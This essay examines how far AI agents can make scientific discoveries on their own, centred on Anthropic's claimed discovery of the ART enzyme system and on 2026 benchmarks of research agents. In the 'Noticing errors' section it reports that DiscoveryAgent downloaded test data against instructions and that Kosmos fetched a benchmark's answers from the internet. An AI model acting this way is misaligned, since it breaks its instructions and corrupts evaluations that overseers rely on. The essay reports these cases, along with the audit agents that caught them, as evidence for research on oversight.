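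If autonomy depends on fast verification, choosing questions would be the last part of mathematics to be automated. A computer can check an answer, but mathematicians learn whether a question was worth asking from what other people do with the answer, which can take decades. In that respect mathematics is as slow as biomedicine. Gusev and Bernal Neira's agents chose their own next questions, but it is too early to tell how good those choices were.

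## When can an AI be said to have made a discovery itself?

Once the proof checker Lean has accepted a proof and experts have confirmed that it proves the intended theorem, the result is settled. Biology has no such checker, so people can disagree about whether anyone has discovered anything yet. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced on 23 September that Claude had "autonomously discovered" an enzyme system in the DNA of viruses. Within five days, some biologists had objected that this was not a discovery, and another had said that his own group found the system first.

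### What the agents found

Many bacteria carry CRISPR arrays, stretches of DNA in which one short sequence recurs at regular intervals. The segments between the repeats are DNA fragments from viruses that infected the cell's ancestors. The cell copies these fragments into short RNAs, which guide a cutting enzyme to any virus with a matching sequence. Biologists have turned this defence into the standard tool for editing genes, so a new system with a similar layout interests them.

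*Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* (Constantin, 2026) describes the new system, which Anthropic calls ART (array-associated reverse transcriptases). It occurs in phages and has three parts: a reverse transcriptase (an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA), a partner gene beside it, and an array of 3 to 21 evenly spaced copies of a short repeat. None of the arrays is near *cas* genes, which encode the cutting enzymes and other machinery in CRISPR systems. ART therefore resembles CRISPR in its layout but may work completely differently.

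Anthropic's scientists tested the array in a wet lab and found that it produces distinct short RNAs, as a CRISPR array does. Constantin adds that in existing data on a phage of *Staphylococcus* bacteria, these RNAs accounted for up to 8% of all viral RNA 15 minutes after infection. Because that share is so large, the RNAs probably have some function.

The team has not shown that the enzyme is active or that it works on these RNAs. The main evidence that the enzyme and the array belong together is that they lie side by side, as genes that work together often do in bacteria and phages. Anthropic points out that only a handful of known systems share ART's features, and that all of them can cut, copy or paste DNA. This is a good reason to study ART but weak evidence of its function, because biologists are most likely to have studied the systems that do something striking to DNA.

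### Who did what

In a single brief, the team asked Claude to find new reverse transcriptase systems in a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters (groups of similar proteins). Agents running on Claude Mythos 5 then worked for 21.5 hours without human input. One agent planned and carried out each task, a second reviewed it, and agents could open new tasks. There were 949 sessions, which many reports describe as "950 agents", though they may not all have run at the same time. Each session used about 227,000 tokens on average.

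The agents collected about 200,000 enzyme clusters, scored 3,564 families of possible partner genes and filed 19 reports for people to review. An agent found ART on a detour from this work, when it read the raw DNA beside an unusual enzyme and noted that it could see a repeat pattern "by eye". Before it wrote this up for people to review, the agent worked out how many repeats there were, checked them against systems already described and looked for earlier papers about them.

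| Part of the work | Who did it |
|---|---|
| Aim | People, who set up a laboratory to look for unknown protein systems |
| Prompt | People, who chose the type of enzyme and the database |
| Search | Agents |
| Selection | Agents, down to 19 reports, which people then reviewed |
| Experiment | People |
| Interpretation | An agent first compared the repeats with known systems; people interpreted the laboratory results; nobody has established the function |

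"Autonomously" fairly describes the search but not the whole study. Anthropic's post says the scientists gave "only high-level direction", but also describes the laboratory's method as one in which agents and humans collaborate at every step. The same team also trains Claude in biology, so some of the team's contribution came before the 21.5 hours began.

Anthropic had been more cautious in February, when, according to Goldman, Jonah Cool presented agents as a way to take over slow analysis and coordination so that humans could make the critical discoveries. He contrasted this with AlphaFold, which had itself solved a famous problem. By September Anthropic was crediting the agents with a discovery, although they had done roughly the kind of work Cool had described.

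### Is finding a pattern the easy part?

The biologist Lucas Harrington wrote the best-known criticism, in a post that the chief executive of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed. Newsroom America's *Biologists Push Back on Anthropic's Claim* (2026) summarises his argument that finding a strange cluster of genes and repeats is often the easy part, and that the real discovery is working out what the system does. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* similarly describes how a biologist might first find an odd sequence that encodes an interesting enzyme, then work out what the enzyme does, and finally alter it to do something useful. In this case biologists already knew the enzyme, and only the repeats around it were new.

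The history of CRISPR supports Harrington. Researchers in Japan came across the repeats in 1987, but only 20 years later did an experiment show that they protect bacteria from viruses. The 2020 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna, who had shown in 2012 how to direct the system to cut a chosen piece of DNA.

In its post, Anthropic uses the same history to argue that the first step matters. It notes that restriction enzymes, which cut DNA at specific sequences, also began as an oddity somebody noticed in nature, as did the heat-resistant enzyme used in the standard method of copying DNA. Nobody could have worked out what CRISPR does without first noticing the repeats. But these are all oddities that turned out to matter, and people have forgotten most of the others. If agents can now find such patterns in a day, unexplained patterns will become more common,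 and each one will be worth less until somebody explains it.

Anthropic and Harrington agree on the facts, since the company says openly that the function is unknown, but they disagree about how much a person or program must establish to have made a discovery. It would have been accurate to say that Claude found an uncatalogued repeat pattern beside a known type of enzyme and that people showed the pattern produces RNA, and few biologists would have objected. According to Newsroom America, MIT Technology Review considers it legitimate scientific work to narrow 200,000 candidates to a few worth exploring, and finds it notable that a general-purpose chatbot can do so.

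### Had a group in Copenhagen found it already?

Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, told the New York Times that his team had been studying ART and related molecules for four years. Anadolu Ajansı's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemini 4 yıldır çalışan biyolog* reports that the team had not published its findings. The team had regularly used Anthropic's models in its research for the last three of those four years, and Mestre believes it gave the models important information about the enzyme. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports that the team had shared its research with Claude.

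Mestre's account raises separate questions about priority and independence. If his group found ART first, Claude could still have found it on its own. Google's Co-Scientist similarly reproduced the unpublished explanation from José Penadés's laboratory, and that test was informative even though the laboratory had the explanation first. An earlier discovery in Copenhagen would help Anthropic in one respect, because it would mean that specialists had independently considered the same pattern worth years of work.

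Independence matters more for the autonomy view. Mestre asks whether Claude reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no earlier published description of ART, that Claude had not been trained on users' input, and that its molecular biologists have no access to records of that input. If this is right, it rules out the two most obvious ways his conversations could have contributed to the result. But outsiders cannot check it, because they cannot inspect the training data or the company's internal access records. Mestre has not shown that any information passed from his conversations to the agents, and has said only that the possibility is worth raising, but he has stopped using Claude.

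The record of the search somewhat favours Anthropic. The agent described a pattern in the DNA in front of it and then compared it with known systems, as one would expect if it had noticed the repeats for itself. This is not conclusive, because training can make a model more likely to notice something without the model mentioning that influence or being able to detect it. A better test would be to give the same DNA to a model whose training ended before Mestre's team first discussed ART with Claude. If that model also reported the repeats, those conversations would not be needed to explain the result.

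The dispute was still in the news on 8 October, when Hunt (2026) covered it in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*. Anthropic's post, last modified on 28 October, still has "discovers" in its title, and its summary still describes the function as unknown.

### Three tests for autonomy

In *Anthropic Says Its A.I. Discovered a New Enzyme System*, Bassi (2026) calls the work a major advance because the AI did it "mostly on its own", but acknowledges that ART may turn out to have no use. The announcement's importance therefore depends heavily on how much the agents did without people. Three questions help decide this, and each can have a partial answer.

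**Would the result have come without the human choices?** People chose reverse transcriptases and a particular database, and an agent could hardly have found ART if they had asked about a different enzyme. How much this matters depends on what would have happened under an ordinary alternative:

dependence on a choice = P(result given the actual choice) − P(result given an ordinary alternative)

Suppose the original brief led to ART in eight runs out of ten, but a looser brief, such as "find something unusual in this database", did so in only one. The dependence would be 0.7, and much of the credit would belong to whoever wrote the brief. If the looser brief worked in six runs out of ten, the dependence would be 0.2. Anthropic has described only one campaign, so nobody can calculate the dependence for ART. The experiment would be cheap by the standards of biology, because each run takes less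 than a day and needs no laboratory.

Human discoverers depend on other people's choices too. In 1967 Jocelyn Bell Burnell, a graduate student at Cambridge, noticed a strange signal in data from a telescope that her supervisor had designed for another purpose. It came from the first known pulsar. Most astronomers credit her with the discovery, although the Nobel Prize went to her supervisor, Antony Hewish. Working to someone else's brief shouldn't disqualify an AI if it doesn't disqualify a student. But Bell Burnell also did much of the work to follow up the signal and rule out interference, whereas people took over from Claude at that stage.

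**Could the AI say why the result mattered?** The agent recognised that the repeats resembled known systems, checked whether anyone had described them and judged them worth a report. This is weaker than understanding what ART is for, which nobody does. ART was also one of 19 reports, so the agents recognised its importance only if they singled it out before any person read about it. If people picked it out from similar reports, much of that judgement was theirs. Asking a model to explain a result already known to be interesting gives poor evidence either way, because language models can produce a plausible reason for almost anything.

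**Did the AI decide what to do next?** It did during the search. The best evidence of autonomy in the case is the detour that led to ART, when an agent turned from the enzymes mentioned in the brief to the DNA beside one of them. After the 19 reports, people decided what to do. They ran the experiments and will presumably choose how to look for the function. On the scale of autonomy, the search alone reaches step three, because each result influenced the next task within a question that people had set. The study as a whole is closer to step two, alongside Co-Scientist.

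AlphaFold does much worse on these tests, despite its far greater effect on biology. When it helped Andrea Pauli's team understand fertilisation, the result depended entirely on people who knew which protein on the egg they were trying to explain. AlphaFold stops after making a prediction, and its confidence score estimates only whether the structure is accurate, not whether it is interesting.

Being indispensable to a discovery is a bad test of whether an AI made it, because most laboratory equipment would pass. Pauli's team might never have thought of the protein Tmem81 without AlphaFold, just as nobody would have seen bacteria without a microscope.

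### Discoverer, author and scientist

Much of the argument about the word "discoverer" is about responsibility. *Authorship responsibilities of scientists who use AI research agents* (Pennock, 2026, *Frontiers in Genetics*) argues that AI research agents cannot be authors because nobody can hold them morally responsible for their contributions. The paper also rejects calling them "scientists". It argues that scientists who use such agents must oversee them carefully, disclose the agents' contributions, and answer questions and concerns from other scientists and the public.

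Pennock defines the agents as tools that can perform research independently. The paper therefore accepts much of what the autonomy view predicts, but objects to giving the agents the title and the credit. Someone could agree with the whole argument and still expect AI agents to run most research programmes.

The ART case helps show what the three duties involve in practice. Anthropic disclosed a good deal, including the number of sessions, the number of tokens and the hours without human input. Its oversight is harder to judge. Nobody intervened for 21.5 hours, but little can go wrong in a database search if people review the results before anyone acts on them. When Mestre raised his concern, the company had to answer him. Claude could not have done so usefully, because a model has no reliable knowledge of which documents it learned from. A human scientist asked the same question could at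 least say whom they had talked to, and would risk their reputation by lying.

Mohammad Hosseini, a research ethicist at Northwestern University, argued with David Resnik and Kristi Holmes in *The ethics of disclosing the use of artificial intelligence tools in writing scholarly manuscripts* (2023) that language models used to write papers should not be listed as authors or thanked in the acknowledgements. They reasoned that both forms of recognition are for beings with free will, who can bear moral and legal responsibility. They recommended that scientists instead cite a model in the text and the references, as they would other software.

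If the argument holds for writing, it can also be made against autonomous research tools. Each decision a scientist hands to an agent is one more choice that the scientist must answer for but did not make and may not understand. Heads of laboratories already answer for their students' choices, but a student can explain a decision and face consequences for a dishonest one, while an agent's explanation may not match what it did. The extended argument therefore supports detailed logs and limits on what agents may do unsupervised, but it does not justify a ban on autonomy in low-risk work such as searching a database.

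An author has to vouch for a claim, but a discoverer only has to find something and recognise that it is worth attention. A child who finds an unusual fossil on a beach and takes it to a museum has discovered it, even if the child could never defend a paper about it. By that standard, Claude can be a discoverer without being an author or a scientist. The word "scientist" usually describes someone who keeps working on questions over years and takes part in a community that checks and criticises the results.

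MIT Technology Review objects to the debate itself. It argues that AI companies could present their systems as tools, like microscopes and supercomputers, but instead insist that the systems make discoveries. Once the standard is whether Claude itself made a discovery, the answer can only be "breakthrough or bust", and useful work looks like a failure. This is a fair criticism of publicity, but who did what affects how laboratories spend money and whom they hire. Comparing an agent with a microscope obscures this, because a microscope doesn't decide where to look. Harrington advises setting the bar high now, so that people will appreciate it when an AI does find a fundamentally new biological mechanism.

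### Can a model trained on human work find something new?

Richard Sutton, who shared the 2024 Turing Award for his work on reinforcement learning, argues that supervised generative models cannot make novel discoveries. Such a model is trained to match examples that people have made. It can produce something that no person has written, but its training gives it no way to tell whether the result is an improvement or a mistake. To find that out, a system has to try something, observe what happens and keep what works.

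Sutton and David Silver developed the positive side of this argument in *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (2025). They expect agents that learn mainly from the consequences of their own actions to make major advances, because insights beyond current human understanding are by definition missing from human data. Their argument is about the limits of training AI on human data, and they are optimistic about what machines will discover.

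The usual reply is that the leading models of 2026 no longer fit the description. Developers first train them on human text, then use reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward when a program confirms the answer. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture is evidence against any claim that such models can't produce something new. But it is compatible with Sutton's narrower point, because mathematics provides the kind of feedback he considers necessary.

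A model can also get feedback while it works, even if its training was purely supervised. An agent that proposes an experiment, sees it fail and tries another is discovering by trial and error. Sutton could answer that the agent forgets what it learned when the session ends, unless its developers save the lessons or train the model on them.

His argument fits the ART case better than it fits mathematics. By checking their work against the DNA, the literature and each other, the agents could establish that the repeats exist and that nobody seemed to have described them, but not what the system does. Laboratory experiments could begin to show this, but their results came after the search had ended. If the agents received those results, chose the next experiments themselves and worked out ART's function, they would meet Harrington's standard for a discovery as well as Sutton's.

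## Where do AI agents still fall short as researchers?

After the search that found ART, people decided which of the agents' 19 reports deserved an experiment. Tests published in 2026 suggest that agents are still weakest at this kind of decision. They are much better at designing and running experiments. Agents are also improving so fast that a test result means little without the model's name and date.

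### Choosing a question

In October 2026, Fujimura had agents running on GPT-6.1 Sol choose their own research questions. Fujimura reports that over five runs they wrote 77 candidate questions in nine fields, from disasters to cultural heritage, but the questions they finally picked were much less varied. Four of the five used the same kind of data, numerical summaries of how each patch of land looks from space in a given year. The first idea in every run was about heat, and the last two studies relied on the same inventory of American wetlands, although the agents in each run had no access to the other runs.

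Some of this convergence comes from the instructions, which required a recent technology and public data to check the answer against, and few datasets qualify. But agents also converged in an earlier development run without that rule, where seven of the 15 candidates were about compression, storage, caching or duplicate data. That run had tight limits of this kind, and the agent seems to have taken its topics from its own working conditions.

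Two AI reviewers from other companies rated the five papers higher for correctness (averaging 4.4 and 3.8 out of 5) than for novelty (3.0 and 2.2). In all but one of their 20 reviews, they found that a reader could partly guess the main answer from the study's setup. No human evaluation exists yet, but Fujimura already concludes that research agents need the most work on formulating questions that matter.

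One alternative is to give the agent a numerical proxy for how interesting a finding is. AutoDiscovery, from the non-profit institute Ai2, ranks its findings by how far the data depart from what the model expected. Ai2's *Teaching future scientists to interrogate AI tools for scientific discovery* describes how ten student teams at the University of Washington tried it in spring 2026. One team got a promising lead suggesting that routine health tests may speed up a lithium battery's ageing. Another gave it 24,000 simulated reactor configurations, but about half of the resulting hypotheses were illogical and none were worth pursuing. On real reactor measurements, it produced about 15 possible leads, which the students then had to sort. The score does not distinguish findings that are surprising because they are important from those that are surprising because something is wrong with the data.

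### Judging research proposals

An agent that rarely thinks of good research questions might still recognise them. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested this for AI safety research. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 135 proposals. Ten researchers with six months to four years of experience scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then again after discussing disagreements with a partner. Models had to predict which of two proposals a researcher had preferred.

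Experts found the task hard too. Before the discussions, a researcher's preferences matched those of others 53% of the time, barely better than chance. Baig and colleagues therefore kept only pairs of proposals where a researcher felt strongly confident after discussion and had scored the two at least two points apart. For the 92 remaining pairs, they estimate that other researchers would agree with the label 77% of the time.

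The best model, Claude Fable 5 from June 2026, agreed with 60% of the labels. For a model that guesses, the standard error on 92 pairs is:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 92) ≈ 0.05, or 5 percentage points

A score of 60% is therefore about the highest that luck could plausibly produce. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored near chance, although they were among the best models on general tests of agents. General progress in AI does not seem to have helped here.

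The models failed partly because they often judged a proposal on how well it answered its motivating question, even though they and the researchers had been told not to focus on this. Fable 5 agreed with the researchers on 69% of the 74 pairs whose proposals answered different questions, so it must have been wrong on most of the other 18, where both proposals answered the same question. When Baig and colleagues removed the motivating question, models improved by 17 percentage points on those 18 pairs.

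The main limit of *TASTE* is that its labels record which proposals researchers liked, not which would have led to good research. Fujimura cites two studies by Si and colleagues in which experts rated AI-generated ideas as more novel than human ones, but the advantage disappeared once people carried the ideas out. A reader on the forum LessWrong also estimated that the researchers had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, and objected that Fable 5 could not search the web.

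Models do much better when someone else has already chosen the problem. Sherburn (2026), in *TasteVal*, set eight open-ended problems in AI research and recruited 24 human experts for comparison. The model under test designed the experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent did the coding. The measure was:

compute multiplier = experimental computing time the best expert needed to reach a score ÷ time the model needed to reach it

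Claude Opus 5.5 had a multiplier of 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37), and its runs cost about a thirtieth of the experts' average. The best models' multiplier has doubled about every three months since December 2025. Their final scores have not accelerated in the same way, so the recent gains are mostly in how quickly models reach a good result. People are no longer better than the best models at designing the next experiment on problems of this kind.

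### Getting the same answer twice

A researcher also needs a method that works more than once. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude’s bioinformatics research capabilities with BioMysteryBench* (April 2026) presents 99 questions about real biological data with independently known answers, such as which gene the experimenters had switched off. Up to five experts tried each question, and together they solved 76 but not the other 23. Claude Mythos Preview had the highest average accuracy on those 23, at 30%.

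Each model tried every question five times. Among the questions that a model solved at least once, the results were:

| Model | Questions | Solved in 4 or 5 tries | Solved in only 1 or 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Experts solved | 86% | 9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | No expert solved | 44% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Experts solved | 75% | 9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | No expert solved | 22% | 56% |

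People did worse than the models on the hardest questions, so this is not a case of human superiority. It is a problem for autonomy, because real research has no answer key. If an agent is right with probability *p* on each independent try, then:

chance of at least one right answer in *n* tries = 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ

If each try has a 20% chance of being correct, five independent tries have a 67% chance of producing at least one correct answer. A laboratory with an easy way to check answers can find the correct one whenever it appears, but a laboratory that has to pick at random will be right only 20% of the time. When Opus 4.6 was unsure, it often tried several methods and chose the answer that most of them gave, which helps unless the methods share a mistake.

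The consistency figures come from an analysis that Mythos Preview did when Anthropic let it study the benchmark results on its own. Staff thought the analysis was sound but found it a little boring because it added detail without addressing a new question.

More recent evidence on reliability comes from weaker models. In *Agents Are Systems, Not Models*, Wiedmann, Girrbach and colleagues (2026) ran open Qwen3.5 models more than 18,000 times on four tasks in astrophysics and genomics. About 54% of the variation in scores among genuine attempts was between runs with exactly the same set-up. Telling an agent to verify its answer hardly changed how much it checked, but giving it a dedicated verification tool had a substantial effect. The runs lasted at most 20 minutes, so the 54% figure may not apply to the best models on long projects. It is still a good reason to distrust any demonstration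 based on a single run.

### Noticing errors

People can catch an agent's mistakes only if they can follow its work. *DiscoveryAgent* (Queen, Ciucă and colleagues, 2026) describes a November 2026 system that records every step of a project. Scientists can choose the next hypothesis between rounds and have separate audit agents search the records.

To test the audit agents, Queen and colleagues planted errors in a paper about one of the system's projects and gave eight people an hour to find them. Four people had only the paper and the code, and they found one planted error between them. The other four also had an audit agent and the full records, and they found 14. The claim that scientists with audit agents find 14 times as many valid errors comes from this comparison. A second find in the first group would have halved the ratio, so the size of the advantage is very uncertain, but the first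 group's low total is still striking.

The audit agents did well on their own too. Queen and colleagues falsified 25 of 50 claims from a project and asked an agent running on GPT-5.6 Sol to identify them. They scored it by F1, which combines precision *P* (the share of flagged claims that were false) and recall *R* (the share of false claims that it flagged):

F1 = 2*PR* ÷ (*P* + *R*)

The agent scored 0.965 out of 1 when it had DiscoveryAgent's records, but only 0.268 with the report alone. It was mostly detecting mismatches between the report and the records. A bad assumption that appears in both would be much harder to find.

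The system also made a serious mistake on a task about predicting the effects of protein mutations, when it downloaded the test data despite instructions not to. An audit agent traced the download to a particular round, and the team returned to an earlier checkpoint and blocked further access. Queen and colleagues had to exclude Kosmos from the same comparison because it had fetched the benchmark's answers from the internet.

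Outside tests of earlier AI scientists found more basic faults. Beel, Kan and Baumgart reported in 2025 that the first version of The AI Scientist searched the literature poorly and that its experiments often failed. Queen and colleagues had several systems build programs to classify variable stars. The program from the second version of The AI Scientist reached a balanced accuracy of 63%, against 84% for one based on expert-designed features. Kosmos reached 85% and DiscoveryAgent 86%. Queen and colleagues were testing their own system against its rivals, but the results suggest that some of the worst faults of the early systems did not last long.

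On the protein task, DiscoveryAgent's predictions had a median rank correlation with laboratory measurements of 0.551 when a scientist chose the hypotheses and 0.531 without the scientist. Human direction seems to have helped a little, though differences between runs could also explain a gap this small.

### Four reasons to doubt the current design

Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026) argue in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* that larger models and better software around them will not be enough for autonomous discovery in natural science. They accept that autonomy is more achievable in mathematics.

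AI agents fall short first in choosing problems. They need something to optimise, which draws research towards whatever people can measure. In the search for solid battery materials, for example, an AI can propose materials that conduct lithium ions well, but a person has to decide whether conductivity matters more than ease of manufacture. Fujimura's agents and AutoDiscovery both fit this pattern. The preference for measurable problems limits what agents look for, but it doesn't prevent discoveries. AlphaFold solved a problem that was both easy to score and important, and an agent found ART on a detour from its assigned work.

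Bisht and colleagues also point out that scientific papers leave out most failed experiments and much of the practical skill of laboratory work. In a 2016 study they cite, Raccuglia and colleagues trained a model on unpublished failures, and the experiments it chose were more successful than those of experienced chemists. A-Lab's misread X-ray patterns show what can go wrong without an expert's judgment. But people can write some of this knowledge down. Claude designed its protein binders with the help of a long prompt explaining how, and Wiedmann and colleagues found that the information an agent received affected its score more than the size of its model did. It is harder to give an agent knowledge that nobody has managed to put into words, such as why a curve looks too clean.

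A further concern is that developers train models to give answers people prefer, which may push hypotheses towards what people already believe. Bisht and colleagues gave 12 models from four companies 102 papers in materials science and biology, and asked each model for ten new hypotheses per paper. They turned every hypothesis into a vector, a list of numbers representing its meaning, and compared pairs of vectors *a* and *b*:

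similarity = (*a* · *b*) ÷ (|*a*| |*b*|)

For the materials papers, the average similarity was 0.64 between answers from different companies' models and 0.72 between repeated answers from the same model. By another measure, ten hypotheses from one model contained 2.9 distinct ideas, and ten hypotheses from ten different models contained only 3.6. The experiment does not show that preference training is the cause, or that ten scientists who had read the same paper would differ more.

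Models can produce ideas outside the consensus. The proof of the Unique Games Conjecture used a construction that specialists did not know, and Co-Scientist proposed an explanation that the Imperial team had long overlooked because of a mistaken assumption. Convergence on similar ideas does less harm when an agent can test thousands of them, because a few will be unusual. It is a bigger problem for a laboratory that can run only ten experiments and gets ten proposals that are variations on three ideas.

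The last reason is that most benchmarks require a single answer and never return the result of a physical experiment. Developers have begun to address part of this problem. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks on raw laboratory data in November 2026, since tests built on images selected for papers may miss the ambiguity of everyday results. But an agent must also use physical results to revise the models behind its predictions. Bisht and colleagues go too far when they write that current agents have no way to do this. The yeast laboratory at Chalmers comes close to a counterexample, because its system turned measurements from one experiment into a new hypothesis that robots then tested.

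### Which gaps are likely to last?

Critics of AI have often mistaken a temporary weakness for a permanent one, and test developers sometimes have too. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of games without instructions, so players have to work out the rules by acting. When it launched in March 2026, people could solve every game, while according to R&D World every leading model scored below 1%. ARC Prize had expected people to keep needing fewer moves than AI, as it recalls in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. By September, GPT-6 Astra had scored 99.9% with an OpenAI adapter that preserves its reasoning between moves, and it used fewer moves than the median person on 96% of the levels it completed.

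In the games, a player quickly learns whether a move worked, but researchers seldom get such fast feedback. Success on a benchmark also may not carry over to a job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models in November on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI, and none met Epoch AI's standard for employees.

Developers can measure whether an agent repeats a correct answer, finds a planted error or chooses an efficient experiment, so they can train for these abilities. In Sherburn's test, AI has already passed the expert level at experiment design. Weaknesses of this kind show the limits of 2026 models, but they don't support the view that AI is an instrument for human scientists. Bisht and colleagues cite a study by Ríos-García and colleagues of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of runs and revised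 a refuted belief in only 26% of cases. They use it to argue that better software around a model won't help, because the software explained far less of the variation in success than the model did. But if the model matters that much, a better one could fix many of these failures.

The lack of practical laboratory knowledge is an intermediate case. A robotic laboratory can record its own failures, and developers can train agents on them, but somebody has to build the laboratory and run the experiments first.

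The difficulty of choosing worthwhile questions is better evidence for the view that AI is an instrument, because the worth of a question can't be scored quickly. Baig and colleagues expect that future models could close the gap on TASTE, and they may be right. But a model trained to match TASTE's labels would learn what experienced researchers currently like and inherit their blind spots. Those researchers also hardly agreed with one another until they had talked.

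Human researchers also choose poor questions, but Bisht and colleagues reply that agents should be compared with science as a whole, where rivals criticise a researcher's mistakes and try to repeat the work. Agents could in principle do this for one another, and fresh reviewers already catch many errors in execution. But agents are less likely to correct a poor choice of question if they all tend to make the same choice, and using models from several companies adds less variety than a laboratory might expect.

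## How much faster can science go if some steps still need people and laboratories?

An agent with excellent judgement about research questions would still have to wait for cells to grow and patients to respond to treatment. These waits limit how much AI can speed up a project, however capable it becomes.

### The speed-up formula

Let *f* be the share of a project's time that AI speeds up, and *k* the factor by which AI speeds it up. The remaining share, 1 − *f*, takes as long as before. The whole project then speeds up by:

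*S* = 1 ÷ ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*k*)

Computer scientists call this Amdahl's law and use it to work out how much one faster component speeds up a whole computer. A ten-month research project might involve six months of reading, coding, analysis and writing, and four months in the laboratory, so *f* is 0.6. If AI does the six months of work ten times faster, that part takes about 18 days and the whole project takes 4.6 months, a speed-up of about 2.2. Even if AI did that part instantly, the four laboratory months would remain, so the speed-up can't exceed 2.5.

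| Share of time AI speeds up (*f*) | *k* = 2 | *k* = 10 | *k* = 100 | No limit on *k* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.6 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.9 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.99 | 2.0 | 9.2 | 50 | 100 |

At *f* = 0.6, AI that is 100 times faster is hardly better than AI that is ten times faster. Raising *f* to 0.9 helps much more.

The instrument view and the autonomy view differ mainly over *f*, since people on both sides can believe that *k* will be enormous. Those who hold the instrument view expect *f* to stay well below 1 because people will go on choosing questions, doing experiments and interpreting results. Those who hold the autonomy view expect agents and robots to take over these steps, which would bring *f* close to 1.

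However, *f* measures how much time steps take, regardless of their importance. A scientist might choose a question in an afternoon, which hardly delays a ten-month project, so people could still make every important decision even with *f* above 0.9. Their decisions would become the main delay only if everything else took days. Conversely, an agent that made every decision would still have to wait four months for the laboratory work.

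### Moving money to the slow steps

The formula leaves out that a laboratory can spend what AI saves on the steps AI can't do. Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, builds a model that includes this. Progress depends on the share of research tasks that machines can do, how well they do them, and how strongly the slowest tasks hold back the rest. With the strength of bottlenecks that Jones uses in his main examples, and machines that are infinitely good at their tasks, the model reduces to:

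maximum speed-up = 1 ÷ *r*²

Here *r* is the share of today's research spending that goes to tasks people would still have to do. Labour accounts for about two-thirds of research spending. If AI took over a quarter of human tasks, *r* would be three-quarters of two-thirds, or one half, and progress could be at most four times faster. Half of the work would become instantaneous, which would double the pace. The money once spent on that half would go to the other half, which would double the pace again. If AI took over 90% of human tasks, *r* would be one-fifteenth and progress could be at most 225 times faster.

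These ceilings are generous because they require telescopes, centrifuges and particle accelerators to become infinitely productive too, which AI can't achieve through reasoning alone. If people kept all their present tasks and every machine became infinitely productive, progress would be 2.25 times faster. If AI could do only half of the machines' tasks, the figure would fall to 1.44. The model also assumes that spending more makes research faster, which may be true when a lab needs a second microscope but not when it has to wait for a mouse to age.

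How much faster science can go depends heavily on how strong the bottlenecks are, and the evidence for their strength is indirect. Jones relies on an earlier study of hundreds of fields, whose median estimate matches the value implied by Amdahl's law. That study looked at differences between the people on research teams, not between machines. He also notes that in economics, his own field, a computer takes a minute to do a statistical calculation that would take him a lifetime by hand, yet the field has not advanced at anything like that rate.

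Dario Amodei of Anthropic has imagined a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", with millions of copies of a brilliant AI working in parallel. Jones calculates that even this would make progress ten times faster only if AI could do roughly half of what human researchers do now. AI could easily pass that threshold in software design and in pure mathematics, where checking results also takes little work, but it might not in drug development or particle physics.

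Anthropic's *AI for scientific discovery* (2026), with Jones as a lead author, applies this kind of model to data on how researchers use Claude. According to a Korean summary, *Anthropic, 과학 연구 세션 20만건 분석 보고서* (2026), research output in statistics and computer science would roughly double if researchers made full use of AI's current abilities. It would rise at most 15 to 16 times if AI did everything except physical work. 新智元's *一周只上3天！Anthropic 35页报告* (2026) reports that current AI could take over 27 to 52% of researchers' hours, depending on the field, with a median of 38%. If AI did that work instantly, the simple formula would give a speed-up of 1.6 for the median field and 2.1 for the highest. Anthropic presents the results as scenarios, not forecasts. Language models rated which tasks AI can do, so the figures could easily be too high.

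### One project or a thousand

A speed-up of 2.2 does not limit a field to 2.2 times as many results, because agents can also work on many projects at once. OpenAI's model worked on about 4,000 mathematics problems, far more than any department could attempt. For a whole field, the number of projects finished in a year depends on the scarcest resource:

projects finished = min(projects agents can run, laboratories can test, patients and data can support, people can check)

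If agents can run 10,000 projects a year but laboratories can test only 200, the field finishes 200. Adding agents increases the total only until laboratory capacity or another resource runs out. For example, two trials of drugs for the same rare disease compete for the same patients. Human attention also limits projects that need no laboratory. Gusev and Bernal Neira expect to need months to review what their agents wrote in weeks.

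Even public data can be scarce if agents can't retrieve it reliably. Laura Luebbert and her colleagues asked several agents to retrieve virus sequences from a public database whose filters work properly only through its website. Average accuracy ranged from 16.9% to 91.3%. In one query about Ebola, the correct answer was 266 sequences, but the same model returned 106, then 15, then 5. One of the resulting family trees put the origin of the 2014 outbreak's virus in 1922. When the team gave the agents a dependable retrieval program, every agent scored above 90% and the best reached 99.7%. Ordinary software engineering alone can therefore remove some bottlenecks, and it costs much less than a new laboratory.

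When a laboratory is already running as many experiments as it can, AI can still help by choosing better ones. Annalisa Pawlosky, who works on Google's Co-Scientist, told R&D World that the constraint is shifting from running experiments to choosing which ones to run. Claude's protein designs bound their targets about twice as often as those in a typical campaign, so a laboratory testing the same number of designs would find about twice as many that bind.

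### Science as a search over combinations

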